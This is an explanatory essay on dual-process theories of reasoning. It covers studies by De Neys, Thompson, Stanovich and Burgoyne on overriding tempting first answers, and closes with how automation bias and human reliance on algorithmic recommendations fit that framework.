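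People can reasonably trust an answer that comes easily in the environments that Stanovich calls benign. A driver who knows the way home without thinking, for example, is usually right. In a hostile environment, whatever makes the wrong answer come easily also makes it feel right, so people feel less inclined to check it even though they have more reason to.

### Correct from the start

On the account so far, people reach the correct answer only by overriding a wrong one. Thompson and her colleagues developed the *two-response method* to test this, and Burič also used it. Participants give a quick first answer, usually under a deadline, a memory load or both, and then take as long as they like to give a final one.

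De Neys reports that people who answer classic tasks correctly have often given the correct answer from the start, rather than overriding a wrong one. For example, people who finish the bat-and-ball puzzle with "5 cents" typically didn't begin with "10 cents". Some participants did replace a wrong first answer with a right one, but this was less common.

Frederick's answer sheets, with "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", show that some people think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. The sheets can't show how common this is, because a person who thought of "5 cents" first would have had nothing to cross out.

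Studies that prevent deliberation altogether support the same conclusion. Lawson, Larrick and Soll gave people a wide range of classic bias problems and found that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. Deliberation clearly helped, but people gave most of the correct answers without it, which is hard to explain if they have to deliberate to reach each one.

One objection is that a deadline may not prevent all deliberation. An able person might solve the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds, even while remembering a pattern of dots. De Neys replies that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads typically don't change the results. But he admits that no experiment can rule the objection out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. Guessing could also explain some correct answers on problems with only two options, where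 half of all guesses will be right. It matters much less for the bat-and-ball puzzle when people have to supply their own number.

The findings of the two-response experiments are limited to people who end up with the correct answer, who are a minority on the hardest problems. Most people who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong would still have to override their first answer to get it right. The experiments suggest that studying people who solve the puzzle isn't enough to learn how others might do this, since many of those who solve it never had to override anything.

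### How can people detect a conflict with an answer they haven't worked out?

De Neys's other argument against the usual, default-interventionist view of overriding doesn't depend on deadlines. On this view, Type 2 processing intervenes when the first answer conflicts with a better one. But if only Type 2 processing can produce the better answer, a person would have to be deliberating already to discover that she needs to deliberate.

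He considers several solutions. People may constantly deliberate with little effort to check for problems. But if that little effort is enough to find the better answer, that answer never required hard thinking. If it isn't enough, the person still has nothing to compare her first answer with. Adding a third system to do the monitoring doesn't help, because it would also need both answers before it could compare them.

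Sloman's suggestion that both kinds of thinking always run side by side avoids the circularity, but it implies that people deliberate about everything. Another possibility is that people deliberate only when somebody tells them to or when no answer comes to mind. De Neys grants that this is coherent, but it doesn't explain why some people reject a tempting answer without prompting.

His solution is that the correct answer must also come to mind intuitively, at least weakly, as what he calls a *logical intuition*. A person looking at the marble trays would then have one intuition that favours the large tray, because it has nine red marbles rather than one, and another that favours the small tray, because a one in ten chance is better than nine in a hundred. She can detect the conflict without working anything out.

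De Neys thinks that people acquire most of these intuitions through practice. When children learn fractions at school, they first compare one in ten with nine in a hundred by calculating slowly, but after enough examples the comparison takes little effort. The practised comparison resembles the automatic end of Stanovich's line, where the actuary thinks of "dustman" straight away.

The argument is strong but limited, because people may also doubt their first answer for reasons that don't involve a second one. A first answer may come slowly and so feel unconvincing. Someone who has met trick questions before may check every answer in a quiz, whether or not she feels any conflict. The argument shows that people can't detect a conflict with an answer they reach only by deliberating, but it doesn't show that everyone who stops to think has the correct answer in mind.

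The term "logical intuition" may also be too strong. In 2022, Ghasemi and colleagues, including Thompson, argued that logical intuition "is not really about logic". A quick response can match the logical answer without being based on an understanding of logic, for instance if valid arguments tend to share a superficial feature that people have learned to trust. People who rely on such a feature would do well on familiar arguments but badly on ones that merely look similar.

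### Do able people have better intuitions?

People who score well on intelligence tests tend to do better on reasoning problems. The traditional explanation is that they are better at overriding wrong answers. If logical intuitions exist, high scorers might instead have better first answers. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues tested this with a method based on the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word interferes with naming the colour much more than the colour interferes with reading, because reading is more automatic.

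Thompson and colleagues set logic against belief in the same way. They showed 112 students 64 short arguments and told them, for each one, to judge either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. One argument was "All cannons are pooblings; no pooblings are weapons; therefore, some cannons are weapons." Its conclusion is believable but doesn't follow. If belief always comes first, it should interfere with judgments of logic more than logic interferes with judgments of belief.

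When logic and belief conflicted, the quarter of students with the lowest ability scores were better at judging believability than logic, while the students with higher scores were better at judging logic. The higher scorers apparently had trouble ignoring whether an argument was valid, even when they only had to say whether its conclusion was true.

The second experiment used base-rate problems with 224 students, who had to estimate a probability according to either "statistics" or "beliefs". Half of them had to answer within five seconds. They missed this deadline on 27% of the problems, but the time limit didn't noticeably change the pattern. The numbers again interfered more with the most able students' judgments of belief, and the stereotypes interfered more with the least able students' judgments of statistics.

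This is some of the best evidence that able people have less to override in the first place, but it has limits. The students saw each part of a base-rate problem for several seconds before the five seconds began, so they could have started thinking about it earlier, although this would have helped less because they didn't yet know which kind of judgment they would have to make. The ability score combined tests of intelligence and numeracy with the Cognitive Reflection Test and a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, so it can't separate capacity from disposition. The problems were also fairly simple, and Thompson and colleagues don't expect even very able people to have correct intuitions about much harder ones, where Type 2 processing should still account for most of their advantage.

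The able students also did better on problems without conflict. They may have been better at following instructions generally, so better intuitions are probably only part of the explanation. They still did worse on problems with conflict than on those without, which is evidence against the idea that skilled reasoners succeed because they experience no conflict.

### De Neys's model of uncertainty

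De Neys's 2023 article combines these findings into a model of when people start deliberating and when they stop. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mostly on how well the person has practised whatever lies behind it. The closer two competing intuitions are in strength, the more uncertain she feels. De Neys suggests that one could write the uncertainty *U* as

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|,$$

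where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. She deliberates once *U* reaches a threshold. Below it, she gives the stronger answer. Monitoring the uncertainty takes no effort, so she doesn't have to deliberate to find out whether she should.

Suppose that the threshold is 0.7 and that four people read about Paul and the 995 nurses. The strengths here are invented.

| Strength of "doctor" | Strength of "nurse" | Uncertainty | Result |
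|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Says "doctor" |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Says "doctor", with some doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberates |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Says "nurse", with some doubt |

De Neys's early experiments found people like the second person, who is less sure of "doctor" than she would be if the numbers supported it, but not unsure enough to think again. The fourth person is right from the start, like some people in the two-response studies, and so has nothing to override.

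The third person's deliberation changes the strengths, and she stops when the uncertainty falls below the threshold again. If she suppresses "doctor" until its strength is 0.2, the uncertainty drops to 0.6 and she says "nurse". If she instead thinks of an argument that raises "doctor" to 0.95, the uncertainty drops to 0.65 and she says "doctor". Either way, she feels she has settled the matter. Deliberation can also make her less certain. If she looks for an argument for "doctor" and doesn't find one, the strength of "doctor" might fall to 0.7, bringing the two answers closer together, and she would go on thinking.

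The model explains a lot with few assumptions, but its simplicity is also its weakness because it relies on the strength of intuitions, which nobody can observe directly. If researchers infer that strength from how quickly and confidently people answer, they can't then use it to explain their speed and confidence. To test the model properly, they would have to set the strengths beforehand, for example by training people for different lengths of time, and then predict who will stop to think.

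In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, a commentary published with De Neys's article, Newman and Thompson (2023) complain that he explained one special case while neglecting a broader existing framework. In that framework, which Thompson had developed with Rakefet Ackerman, people monitor their own thinking in several ways and adjust their effort to match. Newman and Thompson also point out that uncertainty, as De Neys defines it, closely resembles the feeling of rightness. The two would be hard to tell apart by experiment, because his formula also gives high uncertainty when only one answer comes to mind and it is weak.

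In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking, but exclusivity is exclusively in the past*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) call De Neys's model a useful corrective and concede that older dual-process work "overemphasized the importance and frequency of the override function". But they deny that recent theories of reasoning relied much on the assumption he attacks, that only Type 2 processing can produce the correct answer.

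Stanovich can reasonably treat a correct intuition as mindware that no longer needs effort, because he already held that people can practise a rule until it becomes automatic. De Neys cites him on how practice strengthens an intuition. They differ more over how many people have reached that point. De Neys expects most educated adults to have at least a weak correct intuition about simple problems, whereas Stanovich puts more weight on people who lack the rule or haven't learned it well enough to notice that it applies.

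The two accounts agree about someone who has never learned the rule. At fourteen, the student had only one answer to the dustmen problem, and it was a strong one. Like the first person in the table, who has the least uncertainty of the four, she would have had no reason to doubt herself.

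## Who manages to hold back a first answer, and what does it cost?

Somebody who doubts her first answer still has to keep it from interfering while she works out a better one. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, divide this work into two parts. *Maintenance* means keeping track of what the problem requires, and *disengagement* means dropping information that is no longer wanted and stopping it from coming back. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, she has to maintain the total, the difference and the price she is trying out, while disengaging from "10 cents". Disengaging is awkward because she needs the same numbers that suggested "10 cents" for the sum, and may think of it again each time she looks at them.

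Someone solving the bat-and-ball problem can finish without doing the work by writing "10 cents", the tempting first answer. When people face an ordinary hard sum, no answer comes to mind, so they must either do the work or leave a blank.

### Reasoning while remembering dots

If people need working memory to hold back a first answer, they should do it less well when they have to remember something else. De Neys tested this in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006) with 308 psychology students at the University of Leuven. The students judged whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Before each argument, one group saw four scattered dots on a grid for just under a second and had to reproduce the pattern after answering. A second group had to remember three dots in a row, which is much easier, and a third group had nothing to remember.

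In four of the arguments, logic and belief conflicted. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, although everyone knows they can't. In the other four, logic and belief agreed. For example, the premises that all fruits can be eaten and that hamburgers can be eaten don't imply that hamburgers are fruits, and nobody thinks they are.

The dots made no difference when logic and belief agreed. When they conflicted, students who had to remember the four scattered dots did worse than students with no dots. De Neys also divided the students into thirds by how many words they could remember while doing simple sums. Performance fell by 13% in the top third, 16% in the middle third and 22% in the bottom third, though the differences between the thirds were too small to be reliable.

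The fall in the bottom third is the most informative, because the dots should not have affected students who simply went by what they believed and never attempted the logic. De Neys concluded that these students, who had less working memory, also noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it, but completed the reasoning less often. He found the same when he looked only at the bottom fifth. They were all university students, however, and he allowed that young children or people with cognitive impairments might reason differently.

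Because De Neys assigned the students to the three groups at random, he could conclude that the memory load caused the extra errors, but it is harder to say how. A student has to read the argument, work out whether the conclusion follows, and hold back her belief about whales, and remembering the dots could interfere with any of these. De Neys rejected the possibility that it interfered with reading, because it would then have harmed performance on all eight arguments. This isn't quite convincing, since a student who had barely read the premises could still have correctly rejected "hamburgers are fruits".

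To measure the effort of inhibition alone, an experimenter would also need equally difficult arguments about things nobody has beliefs about, such as imaginary animals. If the dots impaired reasoning about whales more than reasoning about imaginary animals, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effort it takes to hold back a belief.

Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 adults aged 18 to 35 tests of working memory, reasoning and *attention control*, the ability to direct one's attention despite distractions. In one test of attention control, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and a letter then appears briefly on the other side. People's eyes go to the flash automatically, so they have to look away from it to identify the letter.

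People with more working memory did better on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, such as the Linda problem, with a correlation of 0.44. Once Burgoyne and colleagues accounted for attention control, the correlation fell to 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people with less working memory go wrong mainly because they can't keep their attention off the tempting answer, rather than because they can't hold enough information in mind. But the result needs repeating, because the researchers could clearly separate attention control from fluid intelligence only after dropping one of their four attention tests.

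### Reasoning against the clock

Deadlines have much the same effect as having to remember a dot pattern. When Evans and a colleague gave people only 10 seconds for each argument, belief influenced their answers more and they gave fewer logically correct ones. Without a deadline, people tend to take longer over arguments in which logic and belief conflict. The 157 participants in Robison and Unsworth's (2016) *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* did so, and still got more of them wrong.

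The most biased people seem to spend little time resisting their first answer. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided participants into three groups by how logically they answered, and the group most influenced by belief answered rapidly. Their speed is consistent with settling for a first answer, but it doesn't show whether they were unable to do better or unwilling to try.

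Deadlines are an imprecise way to study inhibition. Some people answer correctly from the start, even under the very demanding deadlines in experiments that Thompson and colleagues cite, so any fall in accuracy comes from the people who needed more time. They may have needed it to notice a problem, to calculate or to hold back a belief.

Telling people to disregard their beliefs is not enough either. In Evans, Handley and Bacon's *Reasoning under time pressure*, people drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, and telling them to assume the statements were true did not weaken the effect. An instruction may give people a reason to hold back a belief, but they still have to be able to do it. This may be why, in the experiment that Evans and Stanovich describe, only participants of higher ability benefited from being told to reason logically.

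### When intelligence helps

Intelligent people are less prone to belief bias, and so are people who are disposed to think critically, as Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) note. One might expect intelligent people to be less prone to other biases too. In seven studies, however, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many of the best-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. They included these:

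- *Framing effects*, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently.
- *Anchoring effects*, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate.
- *Outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision by how it happened to turn out.
- The *sunk-cost effect*, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it.
- *Myside bias*, in which people evaluate evidence in favour of their own opinions.

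Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy were also on the list. In a further experiment, ability did help people avoid some other errors. One was belief bias. Another was *denominator neglect*, which leads people to choose the tray with nine red marbles in a hundred over the tray with one in ten. A third was *probability matching*. Suppose that a lamp shows red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, at random, and that people have to predict each colour. Someone who always says "red" will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead say "red" on about 70% of occasions and "green" on the rest, and they can expect to be right only

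$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

of the time.

Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps only when a person has noticed the need to override her first answer and has the mindware to replace it. Suppose one group of patients reads that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, and another reads that 10 out of 100 die. The second group may well be less willing to have it. But each patient has seen only one description, and nothing in it suggests that different wording would have changed her mind, so an intelligent patient has no more reason to stop and think than anyone else. In the marble problem, by contrast, a person can see both trays, and in the whale problem she has been told to judge the logic. She knows what to compare, so her ability to make the comparison starts to matter.

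Stanovich and West found the conjunction fallacy unrelated to ability when different people saw the different options. Burgoyne and colleagues showed each participant both "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist", in seven problems of the same kind, and found a correlation of 0.39 between avoiding the fallacy and scores on a standard test of fluid intelligence. Seeing both options gave participants a better chance of noticing the trick, and intelligent participants could take advantage of that chance. Burgoyne's participants also had a wider range of ability than a typical group of university students, which tends to make correlations larger.

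Stanovich later developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a long test with 20 parts. In the Beautiful Minds interview, he gives these correlations between cognitive ability and some of its parts:

| Kind of thinking | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, avoiding belief bias | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Avoiding framing effects, anchoring and overconfidence | 0.25 to 0.35 |
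| Consistent preferences, choices between money now and money later | Fairly low |

If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that about two-thirds of people in the top half for ability are also in the top half for probabilistic reasoning. A correlation of 0.3 means that about 60% of them are in the top half for avoiding framing effects. With no correlation, either figure would be 50%.

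In a 2014 British Psychological Society article, Stanovich and West gave lower figures for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, roughly 0.20 to 0.35. The later figures may be higher because a test with many questions measures each skill more reliably than one or two puzzles. Either way, intelligence gives people an advantage on these problems, though many intelligent people still get them wrong.

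### Measuring the willingness to think

Thinking dispositions may explain some of what intelligence does not. Psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires. One of these dispositions is *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thought. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed a questionnaire for it in which people rate how well statements describe them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones.

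*Actively open-minded thinking* is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to change them when the evidence is good. In one version of Stanovich and West's questionnaire for measuring it, people rate 41 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their score goes up if they agree that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs, and down if they agree that "No one can talk me out of something I know is right".

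A person can enjoy thinking without being open-minded. A barrister may love working through a complicated case but never seriously consider that her client is guilty. She would score high on need for cognition but perhaps not on open-mindedness, and her enjoyment of thinking might only make her better at defending her first answer.

Questionnaires about thinking dispositions add only a little to intelligence tests. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study by West and others in which these dispositions explained a further 3% of the variation in reasoning scores, after accounting for university entrance test scores. They also cite an earlier study in which open-minded people judged the quality of arguments better than their ability alone would predict.

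These effects may be small because dispositions matter little, or because people judge their own dispositions poorly. Someone who never questions her opinions may believe she is open-minded. People may also behave differently than usual when they are short of time.

Researchers can also estimate how much evidence people want before they commit to an answer. Jackson and colleagues, whose work Burgoyne and colleagues describe, called this a person's *control threshold*. People who had a high threshold and were slow to become confident did better on reasoning tests, as did people with high fluid intelligence. Together, these differences fully accounted for the tendency of people who did well on one test to do well on others. In De Neys's model, the counterpart would be a person who tolerates little uncertainty and so thinks for longer.

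### Does the Cognitive Reflection Test measure miserly thinking?

If people can't report their own dispositions accurately, it would be better to observe how they reason. The Cognitive Reflection Test seems to let us do this, because its questions suggest an easy wrong answer and it records whether people give that answer. Stanovich's group has argued that the test directly measures miserly processing, the tendency to think with as little effort as possible.

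Their main evidence comes from 346 university students, who took the test along with 15 classic problems on biases and five on logical reasoning. The students found the test's three puzzles even harder than Frederick's participants had, and 56% solved none. The researchers then measured how well different tests predicted performance on the other problems. Intelligence tests explained 17% of the differences between students. Tests of working memory, inhibition and switching between tasks explained another 6%, and questionnaires on thinking dispositions another 2%. The Cognitive Reflection Test still explained a further 11%.

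Stanovich's group suggested that the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles, measures something intelligence tests do not, which is whether people make an effort when nobody has told them they need to.

Critics object that the test largely measures numeracy, and the study with 346 students is open to this objection. Its intelligence tests covered vocabulary and visual patterns, and the closest it came to testing numeracy was a working-memory task that involved adding single digits. Many of the 15 problems concerned probability or statistics, so the puzzles might have predicted performance on them because students who are good with numbers did well on both.

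But numeracy can't be the whole explanation. Scores on the puzzles also predicted how well students judged logical arguments, which involved no calculation, even after controlling for all the other tests. Numeracy also can't explain why people do better on the banana-and-bagel problem, or why Meyer and Frederick's "careless" participants could correct their answer once they were told that 10 was wrong.

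Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, tested the miserly explanation in a different way. If people miss the puzzles because they don't bother to think, extra working memory should be of little use to them unless they do bother. The researchers therefore predicted that working memory would give people a bigger advantage when they answered slowly than when they answered quickly, and a bigger advantage when they had been warned about the tempting answers than when they hadn't, because the warning would let everyone know that they needed to think.

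The first of two studies gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but the second, which the researchers had designed to confirm that result, did not. Neither study supported the prediction about warnings. People with more working memory simply did better on the test. Rachev and colleagues concluded that miserliness may not accurately describe how people reason.

The failed prediction about slow answers is less damaging than it looks, because Thompson and colleagues' experiments suggest that people with more working memory have better first answers. They would then have an advantage even when they answered quickly.

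The result for warnings is harder for Stanovich to explain, because a warning should mean that people don't have to detect the error themselves. He could reply that the warning told people to be careful but didn't motivate them to be. Most of Meyer and Frederick's participants ignored a much more specific hint, that the answer might be 5. But his theory would be very hard to refute if he blamed miserliness whenever a warning failed. It seems safer to treat the Cognitive Reflection Test as a good predictor of how people handle tempting wrong answers than as a pure measure of their willingness to think. A low score could reflect too little effort, weak mathematics or limited working memory, and three puzzles aren't enough to tell which.

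### Are rationality and intelligence separable?

Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what makes a person rational. He calls people rational when their beliefs fit the evidence and their actions serve their goals. Critics reply that tests of rationality may measure little more than intelligence.

Burgoyne and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at what different tests have in common. The score on any one test depends partly on luck and on features peculiar to that test. If several tests measure the same ability, researchers can use the correlations between them to estimate that ability with much of this noise removed. Psychologists call such an estimate a *latent factor*.

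The researchers estimated a factor for intelligence from ten tests and a factor for rationality from three kinds of problem: problems like Linda's, problems that set a stereotype against a base rate, and Wason's card task, another test of logic with a tempting wrong answer. The two factors had a correlation of 0.54, so intelligence accounted for 29% of the differences in rationality (0.54 squared). A model that treated the two factors as identical fitted the results significantly worse. The rationality problems also still correlated with one another after the researchers removed the influence of intelligence.

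A fourth kind of problem asked, for example, how likely a patient with a positive test result is to have skin cancer. If 1% of people have the disease and the test is right 99.5% of the time, the answer is about 67%. On these problems, participants who did well on everything else gave answers that were further from the correct ones. The scoring may be partly to blame, since someone who ignores the base rate and says "99.5%" is further out than someone who guesses "50%". But other ways of scoring produced the same pattern, and Burgoyne and colleagues left these problems out of their rationality factor. They acknowledged that the result could be evidence against a single ability to be rational.

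In an interview in Beautiful Minds, the interviewer told Stanovich that he had found a very strong correlation between general factors of intelligence and rationality. Stanovich accepted a correlation of 0.50 to 0.60 for a few probability tasks, but he denied that rationality has a general factor, appealing to a distinction between two kinds of measurement.

In a *reflective* model, an underlying cause produces the scores. Intelligence is usually understood this way, so if a person's fluid intelligence improved, she should do better on every test of it. In a *formative* model, the items make up the thing being measured. Stanovich's example is life stress, which researchers may define by events such as divorce, illness and job loss. Losing her job adds to a person's stress, but nobody would expect a general stress factor to have caused the job loss and to make her ill as well.

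Stanovich thinks that rationality, like life stress, is a collection of separate things. Knowing about probability, resisting a tempting answer and ignoring a sunk cost are different skills with different requirements, and there is no reason to expect a person who has one to have the others. He admits that he was late to warn readers about this. His group once calculated an overall score for rationality, which he calls one of his "greatest regrets" because it suggested a general ability like the one that intelligence tests measure.

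That overall score causes him another difficulty. Burgoyne and colleagues report that the total on his own 20-part test had a correlation of 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability, which is higher than the figures he gives for the separate parts. But a total can have a high correlation with ability even when its parts don't. If *k* equally weighted parts each have a correlation of *r* with ability and an average correlation of *c* with one another, the correlation between their total and ability is

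$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)c}}.$$

Suppose a rationality test has 20 parts, and each part correlates with ability at *r* = 0.35 and with every other part at *c* = 0.2 (both values are invented). The total score then correlates with ability at about 0.71. Adding the parts averages out what is specific to each and leaves what they share, including their link with ability. So the high correlation doesn't show that rationality is a single thing, or that an intelligent person will do well on any particular part.

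The results of Burgoyne and colleagues are compatible with this view. Their rationality factor depended mostly on the Linda and base-rate problems and much less on the card task, so they say it mainly measures probabilistic reasoning. Besides intelligence, the problems could have in common a reliance on knowledge of probability, a reliance on a disposition to think, or even a similar question format.

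But Stanovich's reply also weakens the claim he set out to defend. If rationality is only a collection of skills, its correlation with intelligence depends on which skills the test designer includes. The correlation would look strong on a test full of probability problems and weak on one full of framing problems. It makes more sense to ask how much intelligence helps people hold back a particular kind of first answer.

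According to Stanovich, cognitive ability doesn't protect people from myside bias. He thinks the bias depends more on the belief than on the person. Someone who shows a lot of it on one subject may show little on another, so it isn't a stable trait that a questionnaire might pick out. A person who works out that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller may still be unable to give a fair hearing to an argument against their own politics.

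## Is accepting an algorithm's recommendation a heuristic response?

A caseworker who closes a file because of its low score may be accepting the score by default, as people accept "10 cents". But she may also have good reason to trust the program, or want to avoid being blamed for overriding it.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied airline cockpits, made a similar comparison in the 1990s. They used the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and checking information themselves. They regarded this as a heuristic and attributed it to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort, much like Stanovich's miserly processing.

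Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows an automated aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a cockpit display shows a fire warning, without checking the other instruments, which all show the engine running normally. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't point it out. If the engine is on fire but no warning appears, a pilot who relies on the display may not notice the temperature rising.

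Commission errors are more like "10 cents" than omission errors are, because the pilot has an answer in front of her and fails to test it. In an omission error, no warning appears, so she has no advice to override, unless a blank display counts as advice that all is well. Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. They also found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a trained pilot can double-check each instruction as it appears. To guard against missing warnings, she would have to check everything all the time, and the aid would then save her very little work.

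Later researchers have used "automation bias" differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect it with incorrect advice and use "complacency" for what happens when advice is missing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Unlike Mosier and Skitka's definition, theirs doesn't include an explanation of why people over-rely, so evidence of automation bias in this broader sense is not evidence that people took a mental shortcut.

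### Competing demands on attention

A pilot may also miss a problem because she is busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. Most researchers had treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model in which both depend on attention.

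Research has found that people become complacent about automation when they have several things to do at once, so that manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

On this account, a caseworker with forty open files may accept a score of 4 so that she has time to read another family's file properly. She isn't necessarily being lazy, because checking the score would take time away from a child who may be in more danger. Telling her to think harder would help little if she still had forty files.

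Practice with a reliable aid doesn't help people notice its mistakes, even though Stanovich expects people to notice errors more easily as they learn a rule better. This is because people who use a program that is right 95 times out of 100 get a lot of practice at agreeing with it and very little at spotting its mistakes.

Complacency might come from this kind of learning alone. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulation that uses a connectionist network, which is made of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of variation in an aid's reliability. This shows that such a network could explain complacency, but not that people work the same way.

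### General rules about a program

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used dual-process theory to explain over-reliance on AI. Designers often add explanations to an AI system's recommendations, hoping users will notice when the reasoning is bad. This works only if users read each explanation critically, which takes a lot of effort. Buçinca and colleagues think people instead develop general rules about how competent the system is and when to follow it.

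If so, the caseworker is applying a rule such as "the program is usually right" rather than responding to the 4, and would have accepted a 6 or a 3 just as readily. An explanation may strengthen her rule just by being present. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging what each one said.

However, people can't be following the rule "always accept". Buçinca and colleagues report that people who work with an AI system typically do better than people alone but worse than the system alone. If they accepted every recommendation, they would do as well as the system. Accepting its mistakes can stop them from doing better than the system, but to do worse, they must reject some recommendations that were right.

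Some people seem to compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of a special issue of *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand. Participants tended to average the two predictions using the same weights, however useful their own information was. Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 umbrellas and the algorithm predicts 60. If she always gives the two predictions equal weight, she will order 80. She should give her own prediction more weight if she knows about a festival missing from the algorithm's data, and less if she is only guessing.

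### How far does the analogy hold?

Accepting a recommendation is like giving a first answer only if agreeing is the easiest thing to do, which depends on how the system works. The special issue's introduction also describes a study by Garcia and colleagues of hotel managers who received price recommendations. The managers had to change a price to follow a recommendation, but could ignore it by doing nothing. They changed prices too rarely and lost revenue. The same reluctance to make an effort could therefore lead to over-reliance in a child-protection agency and under-reliance in a hotel.

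Even where agreeing with an algorithm is easier, people may find it harder to notice a bad recommendation than a bad first answer of their own. Someone who answers that Paul is a doctor may hesitate because the 995 nurses also bring "nurse" to mind. But a caseworker who opens an unfamiliar case and sees that the algorithm gave it a 4 may have no other answer in mind.

De Neys's model of uncertainty wasn't designed for recommendations, but it can illustrate the difference. Suppose the caseworker's inclination to close the file has a strength of 0.8, and she deliberates only when her uncertainty reaches 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) With no competing inclination, her uncertainty is

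$$1 - |0.8 - 0| = 0.2,$$

so she closes the file. If she had read the school's report first and developed an inclination of 0.6 to send a visitor, her uncertainty would be

$$1 - |0.8 - 0.6| = 0.8,$$

and she would stop to think.

Two field studies in the special issue fit this idea. Drivers on a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow advice about where to go when it conflicted with their own experience or with what other drivers were doing. In a study of loan applications, evaluators improved on the algorithm's decisions when they used contradictions in its output as a reason to override it. Both groups were more likely to question the recommendation because they had something to compare it with, though the drivers' experience may sometimes have misled them.

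People judge their own answers partly by how quickly they come to mind. A slow answer tends to feel less right, and in a benign environment that feeling is useful. A recommendation also lacks this signal, because a 4 appears on the screen just as quickly when it is wrong as when it is right. The caseworker would need some other reason to doubt it, such as knowing that the program has misjudged hungry children before. Even then, she couldn't check it with a simple sum, as people can check "10 cents".

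Overriding a recommendation may be easier in one respect than overriding a heuristic response. To reconsider "10 cents", people have to treat something they believe as only a supposition. The score of 4 is the program's estimate from the start, so the caseworker can suppose that it is wrong without giving up a belief of her own. She loses this advantage once she accepts the score, because "low risk" is then her belief too.

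### Other reasons to accept a recommendation

If the score appears before the caseworker has formed a view, it may act as an anchor. After seeing the 4, she may read the file for signs that the family is coping, and decide that the child came to school hungry because of a mix-up over lunch money. She could spend an hour doing this, so her mistake would resemble Stanovich's focal bias, in which people reason with some effort but only from the view that came to them first. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions when they made their own decision before seeing an AI system's recommendation.

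The caseworker may also accept the score because she has learned that the program is usually right. If it is more accurate than she is, and she knows nothing about this family that isn't in its data, deferring to it is rational. Once she has worked out that the program is reliable, she doesn't have to do so again for every file, and her trust can become as automatic as the actuary's use of base rates. Accepting the score can then be heuristic, because she does it quickly and without effort, and still be rational, because it makes sense given what she knows.

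Paying people for good decisions is one way to test whether they accept an algorithm's recommendations out of laziness or rational deference. If they are being lazy, payment should make them more selective, but if they defer because the algorithm is better than they are, it might make them rely on it more. The special issue's introduction describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people estimated Airbnb prices. Performance-based pay increased both their effort and their reliance on the algorithm, which is hard to explain by laziness alone. But low effort probably explains some bad reliance. In Haduong and Smith's *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants relied on AI more appropriately when the framing of their payment put them under pressure to perform.

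Trust in an algorithm can be reasonable even when the evidence behind it is poor. In a theoretical paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan argue that people who make high-stakes decisions may never learn how good a machine is, partly because of *verification bias*, which arises when they find out the truth mainly about the cases they act on. A caseworker who sends someone to visit a family soon learns whether the family needed the visit, but if she closes the file, she may never find out. She could trust the program's low scores for years without learning how many were wrong.

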